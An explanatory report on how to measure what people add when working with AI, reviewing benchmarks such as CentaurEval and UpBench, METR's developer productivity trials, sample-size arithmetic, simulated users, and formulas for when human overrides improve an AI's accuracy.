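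This design is good because it has all three arms, so it can measure uplift and the human contribution, and comparing the two team conditions shows whether the way of working matters. The person-alone arm also provides a baseline for measuring learning, since people might improve just from an afternoon's practice. Overrides would be harder to record than in medical diagnosis, where it is obvious when the doctor's answer differs from the AI's. A programmer may accept half a suggestion, rewrite it, and then ask the AI to fix the rewrite.

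Kulveit and colleagues chose software because its results are fairly objective, the work leaves logs, and many programmers of varying skill are available. A benchmark published at the same conference in 2026 had already taken a similar approach.

### CentaurEval

In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2026) set out to measure what people add to AI-assisted programming. They wrote 45 problem templates, spread evenly across three fields (software development, machine learning and data science) and three difficulty levels. An AI agent turned each template into concrete tasks by filling in details such as the company, the function names and the amount of data. The researchers tested models on a fixed set of 450 tasks, ten from each template, and gave people newly generated tasks from the same templates.

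One of the tasks was a version of a game in which the player removes matching pairs from a grid and the remaining pieces fall. The instructions did not specify what happens when a column becomes empty, except that the pieces should behave as they did in an old program supplied with the task. That program followed the right rule but was much too slow to pass the tests, so copying its method would fail.

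The 45 participants were students or recent graduates between 19 and 26 who all regularly used AI to write code. Each did two tasks alone and two with an AI, with up to an hour per task. Luo and colleagues varied the order and made sure every problem came up equally often with and without AI. Participants worked in a standard code editor in their browser. For the tasks with AI, the editor included GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Participants could see some of the tests their code had to pass, but the result depended on hidden tests.

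The benchmark has four levels of human intervention. At the first, Copilot works with no human input, though it can retry automatically up to 25 times. At the second, a researcher fixes purely technical problems, such as a missing software library that the AI had correctly listed, but doesn't help with the reasoning. The third is the team, in which the participant uses Copilot freely. At the fourth, the participant works without AI.

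| Condition | Tasks passed | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.67% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 19.23% |
| AI with technical fixes | 2.89% | 4.0% | 2.7% | 2.0% | 30.13% |
| Person alone | 18.89% | 36.7% | 13.3% | 6.7% | 33.53% |
| Team | 31.11% | 43.3% | 26.7% | 23.3% | 50.27% |

The AI in the table is Claude Sonnet 4, the best of the five models Luo and colleagues tested. Working alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 0.22% of tasks, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed none. With technical fixes, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 2.22%, GPT-4.1 1.78% and Claude Sonnet 3.7 1.56%, while GPT-4o still passed none.

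Measured by tasks passed, the human contribution is about 30 points. Uplift and synergy are both about 12 points because people alone passed more tasks than the AI alone. The uplift was largest on the hard tasks, where people passed 6.7% alone and 23.3% with AI, an increase from two passes to seven. Each of the 45 people did two tasks in each condition, so the overall pass rates of 18.89% alone and 31.11% with AI represent 17 and 28 passes out of 90. The overall difference is statistically significant, but the sample is too small to estimate its size precisely.

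The choice of score also affects how capable the AI appears. A task counted as passed only if the code passed every test, including tests of speed and memory. The AI with technical fixes passed 30% of tests on average, close to the 34% for people alone. It wrote a lot of working code but almost never a complete solution. The strict score is the relevant one for someone who needs a finished program, and the average share of tests passed also helps show how far the AI is from doing the job alone.

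The teams also used more computing power, averaging 2.2 million tokens a task compared with 0.5 million for the AI alone. Both K and L in the production function changed, so some of the 30 points could have come from the extra tokens. But when Luo and colleagues let the models try each task ten times, Claude Sonnet 4 still passed only 3.11% of tasks alone and 4.22% with technical fixes. More attempts would not have closed the gap, at least not without someone to say what was wrong with the earlier ones.

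The logs partly show what people contributed. In the falling-pieces game, the AI first copied the slow method from the old program. The participant told it to ignore that program and keep removing any pair it could find. This was still too slow, because the code rescanned the whole board after every move. The AI then proposed rechecking only the rows and columns that had changed, and wrote about 200 lines of code to do it. The participant found most of the remaining bugs, the AI corrected them, and the result passed.

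Other teams failed because the person didn't question the AI's first reading of the problem, or let it follow a wrong approach for more than 40 minutes before checking its work.

In a questionnaire, 23 of the 45 participants, including 12 of the 15 best performers, reported that the AI had suggested a fundamentally different approach. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that AI has become a partner in reasoning. They may be right, but good programmers could also be better at recognising a good suggestion, in which case the suggestions don't explain why they performed better.

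### How the tasks were chosen

CentaurEval's main comparison, 0.67% with 31.11%, depends heavily on a rule for accepting templates. Luo and colleagues first generated 20 tasks from each template and kept the template only if Claude Sonnet 4 solved at most one of them (5%). They also gave ten tasks from the template to each of several leading models and kept it only if no model solved more than one (10%). GPT-4.1 solved no tasks from the final 45 templates during this check.

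The benchmark only included tasks that Claude Sonnet 4 had failed, and the same model was later used to measure the AI-alone score. The very low score is mostly a result of this selection, and a pass rate of 40% would have been very surprising.

An invented example shows how much such a rule can matter. Out of 100 tasks, an AI alone solves 80. A team solves 60 of those 80, because the person sometimes spoils a correct answer, and 10 of the 20 that the AI fails. Overall, the AI scores 80% and the team scores 70%, so the human contribution is −10 points. If the researcher keeps only the 20 tasks that the AI fails, the same AI scores 0% and the same team scores 50%, so the human contribution is +50 points.

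Luo and colleagues also wrote the tasks to be hard for a model, and say they made the full instructions wordier than necessary so that models would struggle to parse them. One of the easy tasks only requires counting the numbers up to a given limit that read the same forwards and backwards in binary, which is an ordinary programming exercise. They defend the obstacles as realistic, since working programmers face vague requirements and badly documented old code, and participants rated the tasks 4.07 out of 5 for resembling real problems. The vague rule in the falling-pieces game seems a fair example of a realistic obstacle. The padding seems a weaker one, because a client could write a shorter brief.

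Some of the uplift is also built into the task design. The tasks include tedious parts that take a long time to write by hand, and the time limit penalises anyone who does so. This makes it likely, though not certain, that people will do better with AI.

The rule did not guarantee that the teams would succeed. A template that the AI fails could easily be too hard for the team as well, and the teams still failed more than two thirds of the time. Their 31% success rate shows that people with this model could sometimes do programming tasks that the model couldn't do alone. It doesn't show how often such tasks come up at work, so it is weak evidence of what programmers add on average. All five models date from July 2025 or earlier, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that better models may solve some of the tasks alone.

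A benchmark built from a random sample of a company's actual tasks would avoid this problem. The GitHub study that Kulveit and colleagues propose comes closer to that, as long as nobody first removes the issues an AI can fix.

### Comparing one model with the next

The essay *Cyborg evals* proposes leaving out the person-alone arm. One group of people would work with the current model and another with the next one, and the researcher would compare the two groups' scores. This would help anyone deciding whether to upgrade, and it doesn't require finding programmers who can still work as they did before AI.

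The drawback is that this comparison doesn't separate the human's contribution from the AI's. In the opening section's hypothetical case, a cyborg eval would show that the team gained ten points from the newer AI, but not that the human contribution had fallen from +5 to −5.

*Cyborg evals* therefore suggests a variant that compares a model alone with a person using that model. In the same invented case, the older AI alone reached 93% of the team's score and the newer one reached 106%. This variant does measure whether the person still helps, and repeating it with each new model would show the trend.

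The essay also recommends tasks without a maximum score, such as maximizing a simulated business's profit, making a program faster, or forecasting events. Such tasks are hard to saturate, since a better team can always earn a bigger profit. None of the existing tests that the essay lists as suitable had a published score for people working with AI.

It also aims to find an exchange rate between human and AI labour, much like reading the production function across its rows and columns. Its evidence so far is anecdotal. Anthropic had a group of AI agents build a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) mostly without supervision. A developer with a doctorate in the subject built another compiler with AI in one to two weeks, and estimated that it would have taken him at least two years unaided. The compilers were different products and the two years are his own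 guess, so measuring a real exchange rate would require many people to do the same task with different budgets.

### Feedback on freelance jobs

*UpBench* (Yi, Liu et al., 2025) tested AI on 322 real jobs from Upwork, an online marketplace where clients hire freelancers. All the researchers work for Upwork. The company depends on clients continuing to hire people, so it has an interest in finding that human help makes AI better.

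The jobs were simple, fixed-price ones that clients had paid for. For each job, an experienced freelancer wrote five to 20 criteria for the work, such as a word count or the columns a spreadsheet must contain. An AI then attempted the job, and a freelancer marked the result against the criteria. If the AI failed, it could get the freelancer's comments on each criterion and try again.

| Model | Jobs completed alone | Jobs completed after one round of feedback |
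|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% |

Some of the 11 to 14 point gains may come from giving the AI a second try rather than from the human's feedback. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not let the AI retry the failed jobs without feedback, so they can't separate the two effects. Adding that condition would be easy and would make the result much more informative.

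The person's role is also unusual, because the same freelancer advises the AI and grades it, using the same criteria for both. This is defensible for freelance work, where the client who asks for changes usually decides whether to accept them. But it measures how well an AI takes correction from someone who already knows what a good answer looks like. A user who isn't sure what she wants may be much less help.

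UpBench can't measure uplift or synergy because it has no score on the same criteria for a person working alone. A freelancer had presumably done each job well enough to get paid, but nobody graded that original work against those criteria.

Yi and colleagues do offer a useful way to decide whether human help is worth its cost. If a method succeeds with probability s and costs c, and a successful job is worth V, its expected net value is sV − c. Human feedback pays for itself when V is greater than

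V* = (cost with feedback − cost without) / (success rate with feedback − success rate without)

Suppose feedback adds an average of $10 to the cost of a job. For Claude Sonnet 4, it raises the success rate by about 0.115, so V* is about $87. On a $50 job, the client should take the AI's first attempt and accept the risk. On a $500 job, the client should pay for the feedback. A positive human contribution therefore isn't enough to justify employing the person. The $10 is invented and the 0.115 may include the benefit of a second try, but the same method works with better numbers.

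### Users with hidden information

*Collaborative Gym* (2024) is a framework for testing people and AI on shared tasks. It has three kinds of task, which depend respectively on the person's unstated preferences, their knowledge of the subject, and expertise that overlaps with the AI's. Real people can take part through a website, and another version uses simulated users.

In that version, the simulated user knows things about each task that the AI under test doesn't. For example, a user planning a holiday might hate early flights but not mention it. An AI that books the cheapest flight, at five in the morning, gets a worse result than one that asks first.

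*Collaborative Gym* gives the person something to contribute by withholding facts that the AI needs, whereas CentaurEval does so by selecting tasks that the AI fails. Withholding facts is easier to defend, because real users know things about themselves that no model can work out, however capable. But the designers still decide how much to withhold, and the more they hide, the more necessary the user looks. If they hide nothing, the AI may do just as well alone.

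Simulated users make it cheap to run the same test on many models. But *Collaborative Gym* acknowledges that they can't fully replace people, and the British medical trial supports this.

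## Why team evaluations are hard to run

Simulated users appeal to researchers because real users make tests harder to run. A researcher can often test a new model on its own within hours. A team test needs people, who cost money, differ from one another and are increasingly unwilling to work without AI.

For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run uplift studies of language models or were running them in the summer of 2025. The interviews covered 16 studies, six on biology and the rest on subjects such as software, cybersecurity and medicine. All but one were randomized trials that compared people who had a language model with people who didn't, so they measured uplift and not the human contribution. But most of the difficulties arise in any test that involves people. The interviews are good evidence of what goes wrong, but they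 can't show how much each problem distorts the results.

### How many people a study needs

The median study had 110 participants, which is very few for measuring anything precisely. Suppose each person does one task and either passes or fails. The number of people needed in each arm is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the pass rate and d is the difference the researcher hopes to detect. The 1.96 comes from a 5% significance test, meaning that if the arms don't really differ, the researcher will wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, meaning that if the difference really is d, the study will detect it 80% of the time. The term p(1 − p) measures how much luck affects a single pass or fail, and it is largest when half of people pass. At that pass rate, the formula becomes n = 3.92/d².

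| Difference to detect | People per arm | People in both arms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,568 | 3,136 |
| 10 points | 392 | 784 |
| 20 points | 98 | 196 |

Halving the difference a study must detect quadruples the number of people it needs. If each task took two hours and participants earned $150 an hour, a study that could detect a five-point difference would cost about $940,000 in pay alone.

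By the same formula, a study with 110 people in two equal arms can reliably detect only differences of about 27 points or more. Hong and colleagues' 2026 trial of novices doing biology tasks had 153 participants. If they were split evenly, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 23 points or more on a task that half of them pass. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of differences compatible with the data, would extend about 16 points either side of the result. AI might therefore have helped people a good deal even if a trial of that size found no significant difference.

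Larger samples reduce uncertainty but don't eliminate it. Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026) describes three randomized trials with 4,867 software developers in total. Developers with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, but the researchers warned of statistical uncertainty and differences among the three results.

Measuring the human contribution takes fewer people than measuring uplift. An AI can usually attempt the same tasks many times at little cost, so researchers can measure its solo score almost exactly, and nearly all the noise comes from the team. Detecting a five-point difference between the team and the AI takes about 784 people, a quarter of the 3,136 needed to detect the same difference between the team and people alone. Many uplift studies leave out the AI-alone arm, even though it is usually inexpensive to run.

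Researchers can also save people with a within-person design, in which everyone does some tasks with AI and others without it. Each participant is then compared with themselves, so a brilliant programmer no longer distorts the result by landing in one arm. If each person does one task in each condition, the total number of people is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p)(1 − r) / d²

where r is the correlation between a person's results in the two conditions. With r = 0.5, detecting ten points takes 196 people instead of 784. Even with no correlation it takes only 392, because each person supplies two results.

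This design has its own problems. Nobody can do the same task twice as if it were new, so the two tasks have to differ, and one may be harder. People may also get tired, or learn something from the AI that helps them later when they work without it. If 16 people do a thousand tasks each, the researcher learns a lot about those 16 people but not much about everyone else.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that researchers share the costs of tests that involve human participants. They mention LMArena, a leaderboard based on crowdsourced judgments, and companies that recruit patients for clinical trials. Shared recruitment would lower the cost per participant, but a study would still need just as many.

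### Keeping the comparison fair

A large study can still produce a wrong result if the AI changes halfway through. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a model had started refusing far more requests after an update, and that his team could no longer get the old version. If everyone gets the new version at once, the comparison between arms may still be fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If some participants have the old version and others have the new one, the researcher no longer knows what the treatment was. The experts want developers to label versions clearly and keep a fixed one available until a study ends. This would work, but only if developers cooperate.

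It is also hard to stop the control group from using AI. Control patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug elsewhere, but anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. Suppose people pass 60% of tasks alone and 80% with AI. If a quarter of the control group secretly uses AI, that group passes 65%, and the measured uplift falls from 20 percentage points to 15.

Researchers can block websites, hand out restricted laptops, or offer an amnesty in which people admit to cheating without losing their pay. They can then exclude the cheaters, but this may make the control group look better than it should, because people who are struggling have the most reason to cheat. Bonuses for good work make a test more realistic but make cheating more attractive.

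Even honest participants in a control group may use AI, since search engines now include it. The experts therefore want every study to state which tools the control group had. An uplift of 20 points over people using a library means something different from the same uplift over people using a search engine that writes its own summaries.

Participants' skill with AI also varies and keeps changing. An expert at an AI company said that a complete novice might get little out of a model but succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use it. Random assignment spreads skill evenly on average, but in a small study one arm may still get most of the skilled users. Researchers can measure skill beforehand and balance the arms, or train everyone. Training reduces the differences in skill, but the result then applies to trained users.

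Researchers also cannot hide from participants that they are using a chatbot, the way a placebo hides who received a drug. Some participants who expect the AI to help may try harder, and others may stop checking its work. Researchers can at least keep graders from knowing who had AI. Whether to remove the effect of expectations depends on the evaluation's purpose, since real users have expectations too.

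### METR's trial with developers

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has struggled with several of these problems. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which 16 developers did 246 tasks. The tasks were on large open-source projects that the developers had worked on for an average of five years.

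Each developer listed real jobs the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each job. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour and recorded most of their screens.

The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had forecast that AI would reduce their working time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed they had saved 20%. Economists and machine-learning researchers had predicted even larger reductions, of 39% and 38%.

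The design was strong. The developers defined each task before they knew whether they would have AI, so they couldn't make the AI look productive by splitting one job into three. The forecasts also helped reduce noise. Raw times were 34% longer with AI, but the tasks done with AI were, by chance, slightly harder, judging by the forecasts. Adjusting for this lowered the figure to 19%. Even so, the confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%, so the true slowdown could have been trivial or severe.

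Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other developers. The developers they studied knew their projects extremely well, and those projects had high standards and averaged more than a million lines of code. The developers accepted less than 44% of what the AI wrote. Someone starting a small program from scratch might have gained a lot.

The trial also had no AI-alone arm, so it couldn't measure the human contribution. In preliminary tests, an AI working alone could often do the core of such tasks but left out things like documentation and tests. AI may well have slowed these developers down while they greatly improved on what it could do alone.

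### The tasks developers kept back

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By February it had concluded that the results were unreliable, mainly because so many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report that some refused to take part for this reason. Of those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI.

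One developer told METR (2026) about avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Leaving such tasks out of a trial can hide the time AI saves. In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and the other two each take 20 hours without it and two hours with it. All ten would take 56 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, a reduction of 64%. If she submits only the first eight, the measured time saving is zero.

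Randomization doesn't help here, because it only affects tasks she has submitted. Recruiting more developers who behave the same way would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias.

The original trial may have had a milder version of this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant admits holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. Some of the reported slowdown may therefore reflect which tasks people submitted.

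In the second trial, the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. The returning developers' change from 19% slower to 18% faster is weak evidence of how much AI had improved, because the selection of tasks had also changed. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It thinks the lower pay contributed to the selection problem but that higher expectations of AI were the main cause.

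There were smaller problems as well. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others had trouble recording their time because they worked on something else while the AI was busy. If an AI takes an hour to fix a bug and the developer spends that hour answering email, it isn't obvious how long the bug took to fix.

METR believes the true speed-up was probably larger than the one it measured. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the data to see how much larger it might be. Using values deliberately chosen to favour a big effect, it estimates a speed-up of about 20%, compared with 6% in METR's overall estimate. But any such correction relies on guessing what the missing tasks were like from the ones developers submitted. It would therefore miss tasks that AI makes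 ten times faster if nobody submitted any like them.

METR has considered several ways to redesign the study. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments and pay more, so that people accept working without AI for a few days. It could give everyone the same task, which would stop them from choosing which tasks to include. Or it could assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would stop people from holding back individual tasks, but those who dislike working without AI would be even less likely to join. The study would also lose the main advantage of the within-person design, so it would need more developers.

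### Which tasks to count

Even if developers submitted every task, it would still be unclear how much AI helps them, because AI changes which tasks they choose to do. In a later note, METR (2026) distinguishes three kinds of uplift. Uplift on old tasks is the time AI saves on tasks a person would have done anyway. Uplift on new tasks is the time it saves on the tasks the person now chooses to do. Uplift in value is how much more valuable the person's whole output becomes.

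METR gives the example of a programmer who works eight hours a day, half on documents and half on code changes. Without AI, each document or code change takes her an hour, so she produces four of each. With AI, a code change takes half as long, and she produces four documents and eight code changes.

- Her old work took eight hours and would now take six, so uplift on old tasks is 8/6, or +33%.
- Her new work takes eight hours and would have taken 12 without AI, so uplift on new tasks is 12/8, or +50%.
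- If the value of her work is the square root of documents times code changes, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or +41%.

Uplift in value falls between uplift on old tasks and uplift on new tasks, as long as people choose their tasks sensibly. If AI cuts the time for a code change from five hours to one, the uplift is 67% for old tasks, 200% for new tasks and 124% for value. Two researchers using different measures could therefore report very different benefits from the same AI without either making a mistake.

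Some of the 20-hour jobs that developers held back from the study may be ones they would never have bothered with before AI. Including them would make the measured speed-up larger, but part of it would come from quickly doing work that isn't worth much. METR's estimate is probably too low for how much AI speeds up these developers' current work, but it might be closer to the increase in the value they produce.

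A test that times only one task can also miss how AI affects the rest of the job. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Developers wrote code more productively, but the gain did not fully carry over to finished software, partly because colleagues had to review the extra code. According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, developers produced 30% more code, but the increase in completed software wasn't statistically significant, and average review time rose from about seven days to more than ten.

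Studies of misuse have a similar gap. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that AI that doesn't help with one route to causing harm may still help with routes nobody tested. The experts suggest that organisations build shared libraries of tasks, so that each study can cover more ground at less cost, but Paskov and colleagues add that researchers may then all measure what is easy to measure.

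Chen and Stratton's method avoids some of METR's difficulties, since nobody has to give up AI for the study. Its weakness is that companies choose when to adopt AI. If well-run companies adopt it first, good management may look like a benefit of AI. The comparison is fairer when who gets a tool first depends on chance or logistics, so one of the experts recommends studying products that companies release in stages anyway.

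### Estimates without a control group

If people won't work without AI, a researcher can ask them how long the work would have taken without it. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

There are good reasons to doubt these numbers. Even after doing the work, developers in the 2025 trial were wrong about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down. METR's staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It found public work by two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

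A researcher can also use an AI to estimate the missing times. METR (2026) took 5,305 records of its staff's work with Claude Code, a programming agent, and asked a language model how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x across the seven staff members. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit. Epoch AI says a similar estimate of its own has a problem because engineers without AI would have built less, or something different, instead of slowly reproducing everything the AI helped them make.

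These methods cost little and can cover far more work than a trial, but the most interesting data often belong to AI companies. METR had access to internal records and staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration probably came from using AI. Staff had claimed in informal polls to work up to 12 times faster, which METR considered very weak evidence. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders largely have to trust METR's judgment.

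### Comparing one AI with another

METR's most recent experiment, a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), let every participant use AI. Participants spent eight hours making a program for training a model run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

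This design addresses the objections to the earlier trials quite well. Participants don't have to work the old way, and they can't hold back hard tasks because everyone does the same one. It is essentially the comparison that *Cyborg evals* recommends.

But METR uses "uplift" here to mean the advantage of one AI over another, so the 1.8 doesn't measure how much faster people are with AI than without it, or how much the humans contribute. We also can't learn much about other research from a single task. Making a program faster is unusually easy to score, and AI may help more with it than with deciding which program to write.

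If working without AI becomes rare, comparisons like this may be the only practical ones left. METR expects that trials could also become more expensive as AI improves, because work done without it takes longer and longer by comparison. People paid to work without AI may also be out of practice, which would lower the person-alone score. The AI-alone arm doesn't have this problem, so researchers should still be able to measure the human contribution even after uplift over unaided work becomes hard to measure.

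### Results that go out of date

The people who commission a study often want information it can't provide. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that studies measure how well people use AI now, while decisions about safety depend on how well they will use it after a few years of practice. By then the model will have changed too. The models in Hong and colleagues' biology trial were already out of date when the results appeared.

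Researchers can test a new model on a solo benchmark without recruiting anyone, but a team test requires new participants. Even the same people would have become better at using AI six months later. A change in the score could therefore come from the model, the users or both. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving some of the new participants the old model, if the developer still offers it.

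The experts mostly advise stating exactly which people, tools and time a result describes, and relying on several kinds of study instead of one. This is sensible, but a government that must decide on a new model this month would still be relying on evidence about an older one.

### Whether simulated users can help

Simulated users would remove many of these difficulties. They need no recruitment or pay, never refuse to work without AI, and can repeat the same task with every new model. They could also solve the sample-size problem, since a researcher can run ten thousand of them overnight.

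However, testing a huge number of simulated users only gives a precise estimate of how simulated users behave. Kulveit and colleagues, citing Hullman and colleagues (2026), say that current simulated users probably underrepresent people's biases, tiredness, emotions and variety. In the British medical trial, the simulated patients scored higher than the human participants and struggled with different cases.

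It is a more serious failure when simulated users struggle with different cases than real people do. If simulated users always scored 20 points too high, a researcher could subtract 20, and the ranking of models would still be right. But suppose real people score 50 with one model and 60 with another, while simulated users score 80 and 75. A developer relying on the simulation would release the first model, even though people do better with the second, and running more simulations would make the developer more confident in that choice.

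Researchers can check simulated users by testing several models with both real and simulated users and seeing whether the rankings agree. Agreement may not hold for the next model, which might fail in ways that confuse people but not the simulation. Kulveit and colleagues expect that wider use of simulated users will encourage more research on how accurate they are.

Simulated users also seem useful for finding faults in a study before anyone pays for participants. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggests piloting the tasks with AI agents, which might reveal ambiguous instructions or a way to pass without doing the work. The agents don't need to behave much like people for this, because a loophole is worth closing even if an agent was the one to find it.

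Training an AI to do well with simulated users is more dangerous. A simulated patient might answer 30 questions in a row, so an AI trained on such patients could learn to ask 30. A real patient with a bad headache might give up after five.

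## When a person improves on a stronger AI

A team test can show that a person improved on an AI's results without showing how. Simple algebra shows when someone who is worse at a task than an AI can still improve its results, and why this gets harder as the AI becomes more accurate.

### The override formula

In the simplest kind of team, the AI answers each question and a person either accepts the answer or overrides it. The human contribution then depends on three numbers:

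- a, the AI's accuracy, so that A = a;
- c, the chance that the team ends up right when the AI is wrong;
- w, the chance that the team ends up wrong when the AI is right.

The AI gets a share 1 − a of the questions wrong, and the person rescues a fraction c of those. It gets the rest right, and the person spoils a fraction w of them. The human contribution is therefore

T − A = (1 − a)c − aw

Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of the AI's wrong answers (c = 0.4) and spoils 10% of its right ones (w = 0.1). If the AI gets 70 of 100 answers right, she corrects 12 of the 30 wrong answers and spoils 7 of the 70 right ones, so the team scores five points more than the AI alone. If the AI gets 90 right, she corrects 4 of the 10 wrong answers and spoils 9 of the 90 right ones, so the team scores five points less than the AI alone. Her rates are the same in both cases, but with the stronger AI she has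 fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil.

As with a saturated benchmark, the gain cannot exceed 1 − a. The person helps only if c/w is greater than a/(1 − a).

| AI's accuracy | Largest possible gain | c/w needed to break even | T − A if c = 0.4 and w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 points | 1 | +15 |
| 70% | 30 points | 2.3 | +5 |
| 80% | 20 points | 4 | 0 |
| 90% | 10 points | 9 | −5 |
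| 99% | 1 point | 99 | −9.5 |

With a 99% accurate AI, a reviewer who catches 40% of the errors can afford to spoil only about one right answer in 250.

The person's own score, H, doesn't appear in the formula. Someone who speaks no French would be useless as a translator, but she could still notice that a French contract has the wrong date or price. If she corrects only those errors, w is zero and she improves on even a very accurate AI. An excellent translator who keeps rewriting sentences that were already right might make the result worse.

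### Clinicians who overrode an AI

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove a closely related result. They assume that whenever the person and the AI agree, the team gives their shared answer. If the AI is more accurate than the person, the team then beats both of them exactly when right overrides of the AI outnumber wrong ones.

They applied this to seven medical studies. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The published counts are detailed enough to calculate c and w. In one study, radiologists read knee scans with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The radiologists' final decisions were right on 203 of the 306 cases that the AI got wrong, so c was 0.66, and wrong on 249 of the 1,242 that it got right, so w was 0.20. The ratio of c to w was 3.3, below the 4.1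 needed to break even, and the team scored three percentage points lower than the AI. In another study, on lesions of the small bowel, c and w were almost exactly 0.4 and 0.1, the same as the invented reviewer's. The AI was right 81% of the time, and the team scored about half a percentage point lower.

None of the seven studies shows people improving on a stronger AI. In the four where the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, the clinicians overrode it wrongly more often than rightly. In the other three, the team was more accurate than either alone, but the clinicians were slightly more accurate than the AI even without its help.

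Campagner and colleagues attribute the failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their own counts suggest instead that the clinicians corrected the AI often enough but too rarely accepted its corrections. When a radiologist was right at first and the AI was wrong, the radiologist kept the right answer in 202 of 223 cases. When the radiologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, the radiologist switched in only 46 of 284 cases. The other three failures show a similar pattern.

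### How c and w change

The table above holds c and w fixed as the AI improves, which is unrealistic. A better AI may make fewer obvious mistakes, so the remaining ones are harder to spot and c falls. People may also learn to defer to it, which lowers both c and w. If the reviewer working with the 90% accurate AI intervened a tenth as often, with c = 0.04 and w = 0.01, the team would score half a point below the AI instead of five points below. Deferring like this brings T closer to A but can't raise it above A.

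She would do better if she were more selective. If she caught only 30% of the errors but spoiled only 2% of the right answers, the ratio would be 15, and she would add 1.2 points to the same AI's accuracy.

Seeing the AI's answer can change a person's own, so people's unaided accuracy on the questions that the AI gets wrong can be a poor estimate of c. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 416 people to 3,957 questions of the kind that arise in overseeing AI, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe. They took the most common answer from each group of three. Unaided groups were right on 36.7% of the questions that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong, compared with 20.6% for groups who saw Sonnet's three best candidate answers with reasons.

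The people with help did better on the questions that Sonnet got right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. A researcher who looked only at the overall score would miss that they had become much worse at catching Sonnet's errors. (The records don't establish that the researchers assigned people to the conditions at random, so some of the difference may come from who was in each group.)

### Errors in common

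A person can correct an AI most easily when they make different mistakes. Shi and colleagues express this with a formula for the share of questions that the person gets right and the AI gets wrong:

share = h(1 − a) − C

Here h is the person's accuracy alone, and C is the covariance of the person's and the AI's errors, or how much more often both are wrong than if their errors were independent. This share is the most a team can gain over the AI if it must always choose between their two answers.

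Suppose the AI gets 90 of 100 questions right and the person gets 80. If their errors are independent, they are both wrong on two questions, and the person could correct the AI's other eight errors. If they are both wrong on six, the person could correct only four. If the person is also wrong on all ten questions the AI missed, she can't correct any.

A less accurate partner can therefore be more useful. Someone who gets 85 questions right but shares eight of the AI's ten errors can correct at most two, while someone who gets only 70 right but shares three of the errors can correct up to seven. The less accurate partner also brings more risk, because they are wrong on 27 questions that the AI gets right, compared with seven for the more accurate one.

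In Shi and colleagues' data, the unaided groups scored 62.5% and Sonnet scored 65.3%. If their errors had been independent, the groups would have been right and Sonnet wrong on about 22% of the questions, but the actual figure was 12.7%. Even so, a judge who always picked the right answer when either side had it would have scored 78%, well above Sonnet alone.

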